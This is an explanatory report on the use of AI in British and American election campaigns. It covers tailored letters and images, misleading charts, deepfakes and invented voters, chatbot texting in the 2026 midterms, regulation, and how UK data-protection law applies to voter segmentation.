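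A British party could test whether such conversations work on real voters by having the chatbot contact a randomly chosen half of a list of supporters, then checking the marked register after the election to see whether more of them had voted than in the other half. The register doesn't show which party people voted for, so the party would still have to ask them to find out whether the chatbot had changed their choice.

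## AI-made letters, pictures and invented voters in British campaigns

Tailoring a message may add little to its effect, but AI makes it so cheap that campaigns have less reason to avoid it. Before the 2024 general election, British activists already had VoteSpeaker, a tool that drafts letters for a chosen audience. It came from Campaign Lab, a network of left-leaning volunteers who build software for election campaigns.

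Campaign Lab's *VoteSpeaker AI generated Direct Mails* (2025) describes the problem the tool was meant to ease. Activists have little time, so they can either write carefully for one kind of reader and reach few people, or send everybody the same general letter and interest fewer of those who read it.

The campaigner works through four steps:

1. Enter their own details.
2. Describe the audience. The two most important entries are the voter's segment and "voter ID confidence". In British canvassing, a voter ID is a record of which party someone supports, so the second entry is presumably how sure the campaign is of that.
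3. Choose a tone and a political voice.
4. Type in the core message.

VoteSpeaker then writes a letter that combines the campaigner's message with demographic information about the audience.

The tool accepts several systems of segments, including Mosaic, the Experian product that appeared in the Conservative and Labour files, and one from the research group More in Common. Mosaic sorts households mainly by circumstances such as age, income and housing, and a party can buy the segment for every address. More in Common sorts people by their values, which it learns from surveys, so a campaign has to guess the segment of most of the people it writes to.

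Suppose a party promises to bring back evening buses. Its letter to older homeowners might focus on the town centre, and its letter to young renters on getting home from a late shift. Both are honest versions of the same promise. But if the first draft adds that council tax will not rise and the second adds that fares will be free, the promises conflict. A campaigner who reads the drafts one at a time could easily miss this, so it would be sensible to compare the promises in all the versions before posting any.

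Campaign Lab's write-up reports no trial of the letters on voters. The main benefit is probably that an activist who used to write every letter by hand can reach many more people in an evening. Each letter still needs an imprint stating who promoted it, but the imprint does not have to mention AI.

### The same promise with different pictures

Campaigns can use image generators to tailor pictures to different voter segments, as VoteSpeaker does with text. A leaflet promising 1,000 new homes could keep the same claim but show each segment people like themselves, such as a young couple holding keys, builders at work or grandparents with a visiting family.

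However, a picture can imply a promise that the text does not make. If the party has not chosen the sites but sends people who live beside the green belt a picture of new houses on an old factory yard, they will reasonably conclude that the fields will not be built on. Nothing in the text is false, and the party can later deny having promised anything.

Campaigns can use pictures this way without AI. In the 2021 Batley and Spen by-election, a Labour leaflet carried a real photograph of Boris Johnson shaking hands with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and warned against electing a Conservative MP. The constituency has many Muslim voters, and many British Muslims object to Modi's policy in Kashmir. Labour Friends of India, a group within the party, publicly objected to the leaflet. Labour had to rely on an existing photograph, but an image generator can create a suitable picture where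 none exists, and a different one for every street.

There is little published evidence on whether tailored pictures change political opinions. The most relevant experiment used a video. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues made a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person, in which a Dutch Christian Democrat leader appeared to joke about the crucifixion. Of the 278 participants, those who saw it thought worse of the politician but not of his party. Among the religious voters the joke was meant to offend, opinion of the party fell too. This suggests that targeting can increase a deepfake's effect, but the targeted group was a small part of an already small sample.

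### Charts, maps and hand-picked figures

A chart gives a campaign more ways to mislead than a photograph does, because every number in it can be correct. Suppose a town recorded 400 burglaries last year and 420 this year, a rise of 5%. If the scale starts at zero, the second bar is 5% taller than the first. If it starts at 390, the bars are 10 and 30 units high, so the second is three times as tall. Edward Tufte, an American statistician, proposed a measure of this distortion in his 1983 book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*:

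lie factor = size of the change in the picture ÷ size of the change in the data

The first chart has a lie factor of 1. In the second, the picture shows a rise of 200% where the data show 5%, so the lie factor is 40.

Choosing the place can deceive as much as choosing the scale. In another invented town, burglary has not changed at all.

| Area | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
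| Northgate | 80 | 100 | +25% |
| Riverside | 90 | 72 | −20% |
| Rest of the town | 230 | 228 | −1% |
| Whole town | 400 | 400 | 0% |

The opposition can tell Northgate that burglary is up by a quarter, while the party running the council can tell Riverside that it is down by a fifth. Both figures are true, but neither gives the change for the whole town. A map designer can be just as selective when choosing colours. If areas with more than 95 burglaries are shaded red, only Northgate is red. Lowering the threshold to 70 turns Riverside red as well, even though its burglaries fell that year. Finding the most alarming local number used to take a researcher some time, but a language model with the council's spreadsheet can do it for every ward at once.

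British parties were doing this by hand long before then. In 2019 the Liberal Democrats used a bar chart that made the contest look close in North East Somerset, the seat of the Conservative minister Jacob Rees-Mogg. The figures came from a poll question that asked people to imagine that only the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats could win there.

Experiments show that distorted charts mislead most people. In *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers*, Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues (2021) ran five studies in which people judged the differences between bars. When the scale did not start at zero, 83.5% of participants saw the differences as larger. Teaching people about this beforehand did not remove the effect, and even PhD students in quantitative subjects were misled.

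Whether an honest chart persuades depends on the reader. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Pandey, Manivannan and colleagues, 2014) compared charts with tables of the same figures. Charts tended to be more persuasive for people with no strong view beforehand, while tables did better with people who strongly disagreed. A campaign could therefore send charts to undecided voters and tables to opponents. But this is one modest study, and nobody appears to have tested the finding on British voters with real campaign leaflets.

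Some researchers judge a page's design by eye-tracking, in which a camera records where people look and for how long. This could help a campaign redesign a leaflet, because a chart cannot persuade readers who never look at it. However, people also stare at things that confuse or annoy them, so a redesign that draws more looks may not persuade anyone. A useful test would also measure opinions, and compare the AI's redesign with both the original leaflet and no leaflet. There is very little evidence of that quality on tailored charts and images in elections.

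### Street interviews with people who do not exist

Before the 7 May 2026 elections for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and English councils, a video circulated on Facebook showing a presenter asking people in the street how they would vote. All but one chose Reform UK, and the other chose Restore, a rival party on the right. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that none of these people was real.

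Full Fact's best evidence was SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into what they create or alter. It found the watermark in both the pictures and the sound. The video also contained the kind of mistakes that image generators make, such as a number 73 bus with "London" as its destination, a shop called "Local Shop" and strange writing on a bus stop.

Full Fact had already checked other AI fakes from the same account but did not identify who ran it. Its findings do not connect the video to Reform UK. A supporter acting alone, someone earning money from views or a hostile outsider could have made it. The party appeared to benefit from the video, but that is not evidence that it was involved.

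These interviewees resemble the AI personas that pollsters and campaigns use, but a strategist who consults a persona knows that it is artificial, while the Facebook video presented its artificial voters to the public as real. Novelli and colleagues wanted parties never to present simulated opinion this way. If the video persuaded anyone, it did so by giving the impression that ordinary people had already made up their minds. No experiment has measured its effect, so how many people it influenced is unknown.

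Genuine street interviews are poor evidence of opinion too. If 30% of a town supports a party, six passers-by picked at random would all support it only about once in 1,400 attempts, but an editor who interviews 60 people can easily find six supporters. The editor still has to find real people who hold the views they express. A campaign that invents voters has neither constraint, and could match their accents, ages and shopfronts to each group of voters it targets.

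A fake of a real politician does a different kind of damage.

| | Invented voter | Fake of a real politician |
|---|---|---|
| What viewers get wrong | How many ordinary people support a party | What a particular person said or did |
| Who can deny it | Nobody, since the person does not exist | The politician, often within minutes |
| Who could sue for defamation | Nobody | The politician, at their own expense |
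| Main evidence that it is fake | Watermarks and visual slips | The same, plus the politician's own account |

The invented voter is therefore harder to rebut. But a single clip of six strangers can hardly change an election, while a convincing fake announcement by a party leader on the eve of polling might.

### Fakes of politicians

In October 2025, during Ireland's presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. It urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly went on to win. In the same month another fake showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman went to the police, who decided that the video did not meet the test for a crime. (LabourList (2025) names the force as Norfolk Police, and Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, as the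 Met.)

PoliticsHome lists AI videos that presented invented policies as fact, often with doctored footage of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The policies included a 32-hour working week from the start of 2026 and a duty to tell the government about large cash withdrawals. People who believe such a video may blame the government for something it never proposed.

In 2024 research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, 56% of people were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on that year's election, and 46% were not sure whether they had come across one (cited in Full Fact, 2026).

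Deepfakes may be no more believable than older kinds of fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans invented scandals as videos, audio recordings or written headlines, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Many people believed the videos, but no more than believed the same stories as audio or text. Today's deepfakes are better than the ones in the study, so the result may understate the danger. Still, it suggests that a law aimed only at AI video would leave out much of what misleads voters.

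### The argument over a ban

One reason British ministers have given for not creating a specific offence is that existing offences already deal with deepfakes meant to influence elections. A minister in the Conservative government told the Lords this in May 2024, citing foreign interference, false communications and offences under the Representation of the People Act (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

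Freeman's case tested that claim, and the existing law did not help him. The false communications offence, created by the Online Safety Act 2023, requires an intention to cause the audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who wrongly believes that an MP has changed party has probably not been harmed in that sense. Mortimer adds that the Act would probably catch only sexual deepfakes of politicians, and that there appear to have been no prosecutions for malicious communications over political ones. Mortimer also notes that suing for defamation would mean an expensive civil claim against an account that is often anonymous.

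Several peers called for a ban on AI-made fake video and audio of politicians and candidates when the Lords debated the government's elections bill, the Representation of the People Bill, on 30 November 2026. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Connolly and Freeman videos. The government refused, this time saying that there is no "reliable" way to tell whether AI made a piece of content.

When fakes are rare, an automatic detector can flag more genuine posts than fakes. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of AI fakes and 99% of other posts, and scans three million posts, of which 3,000 are fakes. It would catch 2,970 fakes but also wrongly flag 29,970 other posts, so a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove about ten genuine posts for every fake. Watermarks such as SynthID produce fewer false alarms, but SynthID marks only content from tools that use it, so an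 unmarked video could still be a fake from another program.

The government's reason is a much weaker argument against a criminal offence, though. A court has to decide only whether one person knowingly published one fake, not classify three million posts, and it can hear from the politician, look at the original footage and examine the defendant's devices. In Freeman's case, nobody needed a detector to learn that he had not defected, and the police stopped because of what the law covers.

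LabourList proposed a narrow offence of using AI or digital tools to "deceive voters about who's speaking", which would not cover satire or criticism. The offence would still be hard to draft. A parody that is obvious to its first audience may fool people who see it later without its caption, and a law broad enough to cover every misleading clip could be used against opponents. A narrow offence would also probably not cover the street interviews, because they don't impersonate anyone.

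Prosecution is slow in any case. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, which regulates party finance and election advertising, expects that tracing the people behind a deepfake would usually take weeks or months, long after polling day. The Commission therefore aims to warn a candidate or party within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing, roughly the time a post takes to go viral (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

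The Commission tried an AI system during the May 2026 elections. It scanned about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to the social media companies or the police. About one flag in 15 was therefore serious, which is manageable when people can review all 147. The published figures don't show how many misleading posts the system missed. Rangarajan said that the ten had not had a large effect, but that an attempt to use deepfakes against Britain was "absolutely certain".

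The method suits fakes of politicians, since a warned candidate can issue a denial, but it would do less about invented voters, because there is no one to warn. Rangarajan also wanted the Commission to focus on falsehoods that could disrupt the election itself, such as a claim that a candidate has withdrawn, and said it should not judge rival claims between candidates.

Another approach is to certify what is genuine. In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester asked ministers to press for common international standards on provenance, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes* (2026) records. Under these standards, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, which a party could use to prove that its leader's speech was real. But the record is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, and most genuine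 videos have none, so for now a missing record is very little evidence that a video is fake.

Proof that a recording is genuine also helps voters hold politicians to account, because a politician caught on camera can claim that the footage is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such claims in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed when it was shown on video. Video may become less effective against false denials as people learn how easily AI can make convincing footage.

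### Whether labels change belief

Full Fact criticised the account behind the street interviews for giving no sign that AI had made them. In *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy*, it also asked for stronger rules on political deepfakes and a public library of political adverts. Labels appeal to people who dislike bans, because the material stays up and voters can judge it for themselves. But people who set out to deceive won't label their own material, so platforms would have to do most of the labelling, and they face the same detection problem as the government.

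Where labels do appear, they have some effect on whether people believe a factual claim. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". An honest campaign that labels its material may therefore lose some trust that a dishonest one keeps by leaving the label off.

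Labelling an argument as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those given a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved. This is reasonable, because an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker if a machine wrote it. For the same reason, a label on a VoteSpeaker letter would probably have little effect on its readers' opinions.

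The street interviews are different because their whole effect depends on viewers thinking the people exist. A label directly counters that belief, though perhaps not completely. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person, even after being warned that the video was fake.

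Partial labelling can also make unlabelled material more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when only some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than they otherwise would have. If platforms label only the videos in which they detect a watermark, a fake made with a tool that doesn't add one could gain credibility.

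The wording of the label also matters. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed that AI had written them with no human involved. If a party used AI to brighten a photograph of a real nurse, and its leaflet had the same "made with AI" label as a video of invented voters, people would distrust the leaflet for the same reason. A more useful label would describe what the AI did, for example by stating that nobody in the video is a real person.

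## AI campaign texting in the 2026 American midterms

British campaigns have mostly used AI to write to voters. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, which chose the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, some campaigns also used it to hold text conversations with them. If a voter replied to a text about a candidate, a language model carried on the conversation.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published a few days before the vote, reports that a growing number of campaigns were trying AI-powered texting. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not support. He said using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and defended it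 as another way to make people feel heard.

Earlier attempts had gone badly. In 2024 Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign offered voters a chatbot, and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI phone caller. Both campaigns got a lot of press coverage but neither candidate won, according to a Social Science Research Council report based on 20 interviews. OpenAI suspended Kennedy's chatbot, which came back on another company's model.

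### How a conversation works

Convos, a start-up that sells AI texting, loads a candidate's biography, policies and event details into its system, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person nearly always writes and sends the opening text and the AI replies when somebody answers. Convos advises clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. The bot then replies within 30 seconds, in any language, notes what the voter cares about, and stops if the voter asks it to.

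Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, has said that Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's own material. That is probably a loose description, since a model trained only on a candidate's website could not hold a conversation. CBS News describes these agents as language models loaded with approved material. The usual method is to give a general model the candidate's documents and tell it to answer from them. This makes invented answers less common but does not rule them out, and the voter hears only the candidate's side.

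Campaigns differ in whether they tell people they are texting a machine. Convos encourages campaigns to say so in the first message but does not require it. Andrew Missey, its co-founder, says some people have longer conversations when they know, though he admits the evidence is anecdotal.

### What the senders report

The best-documented case came seven months before the midterms, in an election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). One message read, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". This is only a partial disclosure, since a reader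 might not take "virtual assistant" to mean AI. Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did.

The reply rate was therefore about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another supplier, told Javaid that a much higher share of people respond, 5% to 10%, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per 100 texts. The two statements are consistent if he counted only the longer exchanges as conversations. Some replies are presumably requests to stop, so a high reply rate can also be a sign of annoyance.

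Missey's example in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) is a campaign that texts 100,000 people and has to handle 20,000 replies. That 20% reply rate is twice the top of Santalucia's range and more than 20 times the rate in Wisconsin.

### Whether the texts changed any votes

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent measurement of the texts' effects. Taylor won easily, but the race was lopsided, so the win is not evidence that the bot helped.

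A rough calculation suggests the effect could be small. Suppose all 10,000 people who replied had a proper conversation, and one in 25 of them then voted for Taylor instead of staying at home. These generous assumptions give 400 votes, or one for every 2,750 texts. At an assumed three cents a text, the group would have spent $33,000, or about $80 a vote.

In a case like Wisconsin, comparing turnout between a texted half of the list and an untexted half would not detect the effect, because it would be too diluted. Turnout among the 550,000 people texted would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 points. A campaign would learn more by randomly assigning half of the people who reply to the AI conversation and half to a fixed answer with a link. With 5,000 people in each half, chance would typically produce a gap of one point,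 so a rise of four points would stand out. American voter files record who voted, so checking turnout would cost little.

Evidence on AI-made adverts is not much better. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). But a party can lose in a bad year even with effective adverts, so election results alone are not enough to judge the adverts' effect.

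### Voter files, scores and simulated voters

American campaigns begin with more official data than British ones. A 2002 federal law requires each state that registers voters to keep a single computerised list of them. A typical file gives a person's name, address, age and the elections they voted in. About 30 states also record the party a voter registered with, and several southern states record race. A campaign in Georgia can therefore look up a voter's race in the official file, whereas the British Conservatives paid a supplier to guess it from surnames. Candidates and parties can generally obtain these files, and in Wisconsin anyone can buy the whole list for $12,500. Commercial firms add phone numbers and consumer data, and sell the result with scores attached.

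Wisconsin does not register voters by party, so Defend Our Courts could not have looked up who was undecided. Campaigns do not interview 1.1 million people to find out, so most of those labels were almost certainly predictions. A committed supporter of the other candidate who was wrongly labelled undecided would have received the same texts as everyone else.

American campaigns have scored individual voters for more than 20 years. Before 2004 they organised by precinct, the smallest voting district. Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's campaign that year, says in Pazzanese (2026), *You like Ike*, that the campaign began using an algorithm to predict who would support Bush and who needed persuading, wherever they lived. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made such analysis part of its structure. Fagen and the Democratic strategist Doug Sosnik think little changed between then and the arrival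 of AI.

Resonate, the data company with 10 voter segments and personas, also arranged to offer more than 1,000 segments through Yahoo's advertising system. Digiday, an advertising trade publication, reports that these drew on shopping habits and health categories as well as political affiliation. Axios reports in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that Republicans were also polling simulated voters built by a company called Aaru, and praised how well it modelled the electorate of a particular area. Robert Tatterson, whose company Amygdala sells "Voter Digital Twins", urges campaigns in *Embrace AI* (2026) to let AI handle polling, message testing and targeting. He offers no accuracy figures, and synthetic respondents have often matched real people poorly in tests.

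Campaigns mostly keep secret how they combine these tools with the voter file. Santalucia says clients do not want to give away their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public would react.

In *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting*, Davis used GPT-4o to classify the captions of Meta adverts from Kamala Harris's campaign and others. The captions' themes and emotional tone differed significantly with the age, gender and state of the people the adverts were aimed at. Part of the difference may come from Meta, whose software decides which members of an audience see an advert.

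Texting improves a campaign's data on voters. A score for "cares about health care" is inferred, whereas a voter who tells a bot about her insulin bill supplies the fact herself, probably without thinking of it as a database entry. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered in this election will help them aim future adverts at "hyper-specific audiences". Fagen expects that, perhaps by 2032, a target audience of "20 million people will get 20 million different campaigns". Experiments so far suggest that those versions would be only slightly more persuasive than a single good one.

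### The campaigners' case

Campaigners argue that AI lets them answer the people they text. Missey writes that sending 100,000 texts was always easy, but replying to the people who texted back was hard. Carroll told KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that the bot is as much a tool for voters as for the campaign, because they can text the number again at any point before the election. This is more useful than a leaflet for a voter who has a late-night question about a candidate's view on property tax.

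Cost matters most to small campaigns. Wilson says that generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less", and a candidate like Parsi has too few volunteers to talk to a whole district. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number.

Campaigners also claim to be listening better. Santalucia says his firm hears from voters "at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". Real people's questions are better evidence of what voters want than an AI persona's answers. But perhaps one in a hundred people who get a political text reply to it, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. A strategist who treats their questions as the whole electorate's will make a common polling mistake, which a very large sample does not correct.

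### Consent, disclosure and unequal access

Few recipients asked for these texts. Stefanie Party, who moved from Chile to Cleveland in 2025, told Javaid that she got up to five political texts a day, could not tell who had sent them and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats, thinks campaigns ruined texting by overusing it, and that they should use AI to find new ways to reach people instead of trying to rescue a channel people already hate.

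Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who sell ordinary campaign texting and could lose business to AI bots. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting company Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He says a disclaimer would make it much better but would defeat the original purpose of texting, which was to put volunteers in touch with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries about false answers and about people deliberately leading the bot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. False answers about voting itself would do more harm. In KBIA's *Missouri House committee shuts down regulations on AI political messaging* (2026), Missouri election official Brianna Lennon says a chatbot named the winner of an election days before it took place.

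Access to the tools differed more by party than by wealth. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would do most of the AI campaigning, and this was right for adverts. Wilson attributes the gap to Democrats' greater concern about AI's environmental footprint and its effect on unions. Texting looks more mixed, since Parsi and the group backing Taylor were both on the Democratic or liberal side. A campaign can also lose its tool when an AI company enforces its terms, as happened with Kennedy's chatbot.

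### What Americans think, and whether they punish it

In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85% of Americans thought that AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The question did not distinguish fake videos from chatbots that answer questions about bus routes.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies conducted in 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans. The studies distinguished campaign operations, such as drafting content, from voter outreach, such as targeting and personalised appeals, and from deception, such as deepfakes. In the first study, 1,199 people judged examples of each. People generally disliked AI in campaigns but were especially critical of deception, which they saw as breaking the rules of fair politics.

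The third study tested whether disapproval harms a party. It randomly assigned 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents to read about Democrats using AI deceptively, read about Republicans doing so, or read nothing. The party's favourability did not fall significantly among its supporters or its opponents. Learning of deceptive uses did increase support for strict regulation, including a ban on all AI development.

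With about 500 people in each combination of party and story, the study could have missed a small penalty. Reading a description of deception is also a milder experience than discovering that a bot has fooled you. Still, the result fits what campaigns did in 2026, when Republican groups bought AI adverts on a large scale despite the polls. If voters do not punish deception, a campaign has even less to fear from an openly labelled chatbot. But Santalucia's clients are reluctant to talk about their chatbots, which suggests that they are less sure of this.

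### Federal rules

The rules on AI voices are stricter than those on AI texts. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them to skip the Democratic primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with such a voice, though press reports often describe the ruling as a ban. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

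The same Act requires consent for texts only if an "autodialer" sends them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that word to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign texting a list of named voters normally falls outside that definition, and the national Do Not Call list covers sales calls, not political ones. Wilson says a human sends the first message, which also helps the campaign because the FCC has treated texting that needs a person to send each message as outside the autodialer rule. Once a voter replies, the campaign can more easily argue that the voter chose the conversation.

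The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as an opponent's campaign applies regardless of the technology used. A bot that speaks for its own candidate does not break that ban. The FEC lost its quorum in 2025, and without one it cannot make rules or impose fines. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that there was still no federal policy on disclosing the use of AI in campaigns.

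The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal law protects particular kinds of records, such as those held by doctors and banks, but a campaign may infer a person's politics and store that guess without the person's consent. The European Union requires explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political adverts online.

### State laws and the First Amendment

States have filled part of the gap. KBIA reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states that had regulated AI-made political messages by May 2026. Utah requires adverts to disclose the use of AI. A Missouri bill to require similar disclaimers died in committee. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a Texas bill that passed the state House in 2025 but did not become law.

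Disclosure can be minimal. KION, a Californian broadcaster, describes a Republican advert with a fake Talarico in which the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small type in a corner for about three seconds near the start, and again while he spoke.

Outright bans conflict with the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false or mocking. California made it illegal to spread materially deceptive AI-made election content in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls sued after posting a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text on screen, which would have filled Kohls's whole video. The judge also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove such content,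 because federal law shields them from liability for what users post. In January 2025, a judge in Minnesota refused on procedural grounds to block a deepfake law there, without deciding whether it violated free speech.

Only a few rules deal with chatbots. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to Javaid, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. These laws are the closest to the texting described here, but they don't restrict whom a campaign texts or why.

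| Rule | What it controls | Effect on sorting voters into segments |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Calls to mobiles without consent | None |
| Autodialer rule | Texts to randomly or sequentially generated numbers | None |
| FEC position | Posing as an opponent's campaign | None |
| State laws on AI-made political content | Labels and some bans | None |
| Chatbot rules in North Dakota and California | What the first message must disclose | None |
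| State privacy laws | How businesses handle personal data | Slight, through the firms that sell data |
| State voter-file rules | Who gets the file and what it contains | Slight, by limiting the raw material |

About 20 states have general privacy laws, but these are written for businesses and mostly don't cover campaigns. They can still reduce the data available to campaigns. Since August 2026, data brokers registered in California have had to act on deletion requests that residents send to all of them at once through a state website. Public records are exempt, so a voter's registration, address and turnout history stay available.

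A state that tried to restrict segmentation directly would also face a constitutional problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing, holding that restricting the use of information in marketing restricts speech. Campaigns would rely on that case, and political speech usually gets more protection than drug marketing.

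## British data-protection law applied to an AI-built voter group

British data-protection law covers most of the process by which a campaign sorts voters, while hardly any rule in the United States limits it. Farah Bennett, a hypothetical voter, is a 44-year-old pharmacist with a mortgage on a house in a marginal English seat. She has never joined a political party or told one how she votes. A registered party buys information about her, puts her in a segment of 40,000 people that it calls "Stretched Homeowners", puts questions to an AI persona representing that segment, and sends her a leaflet and an online advert.

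Three laws apply. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept from EU law after Brexit, sets the general rules for personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds exceptions and detail. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR) cover emails, texts, calls and cookies. The ICO explains how these laws apply to campaigns in its *Guidance for the use of personal data in political campaigning*, which is not law.

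Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", such as a printing firm, follows a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

| Step | Personal data about Farah? | Main rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral register entry | Yes | Public-interest basis, backed by electoral law | Party and candidate, separately |
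| Bought consumer data | Yes, once attached to her name | Legitimate interests test and duty to inform her | Data broker and party |
| Segment label and support score | Yes, with extra protection | Special condition for registered parties | Party, and often its analytics supplier |
| AI persona of the segment | Usually not | Usually none | Whoever holds the survey answers behind it |
| Addressed leaflet | Yes | Right to object | Party |
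| Online advert | Usually | Cookie consent, duty to inform, right to object | Party and platform, jointly |

An analytics supplier may share legal responsibility for voters' data with the party that hires it. The ICO (2022) gives the example of a research company hired to model voters. If the company chooses the sample, the questions and the method, it is a joint controller with the party. An AI firm that decides which data to use and how to form the segments would probably be one too.

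### From the register to a bought profile

Farah's record starts with her name and address on the full electoral register, which parties are legally entitled to receive. Any use of personal data needs a legal ground, or "lawful basis". In *Lawful bases*, the ICO names three that cover nearly all campaigning.

The first lawful basis is a task in the public interest, which under the 2018 Act includes activities that support or promote "democratic engagement". The term is broad enough to cover canvassing, surveys, fundraising and getting people to vote. But the task must also be grounded in another law. Electoral law meets this requirement for the register, but most campaigners have no similar law to rely on for the data they add to it. The ICO says people often mistake this basis for a general exemption.

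For the added data, a party will usually rely on the second basis, "legitimate interests", which requires a written three-part test. Suppose the party has bought estimates of Farah's income, mortgage, children and newspaper.

1. **Does the party have a legitimate interest?** It does, because it wants to win votes.
2. **Does it need this data?** The data must be more than merely useful, and the party must have no less intrusive way that would reasonably work.
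3. **Do Farah's interests outweigh the party's?** They probably do if she would not expect this use of her data or if it would cause her unjustified harm.

The second part is harder to pass than parties may assume. In the largest British experiment, tailoring added less than half a point to a message's effect, so a party would struggle to show that it needs to know Farah's income to write to her about mortgages. It has a better case for using data to decide whom to visit, because visiting the wrong person can lead to a vote for an opponent.

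The third basis is consent. A party that relies on consent cannot switch to another basis if the voter later withdraws it.

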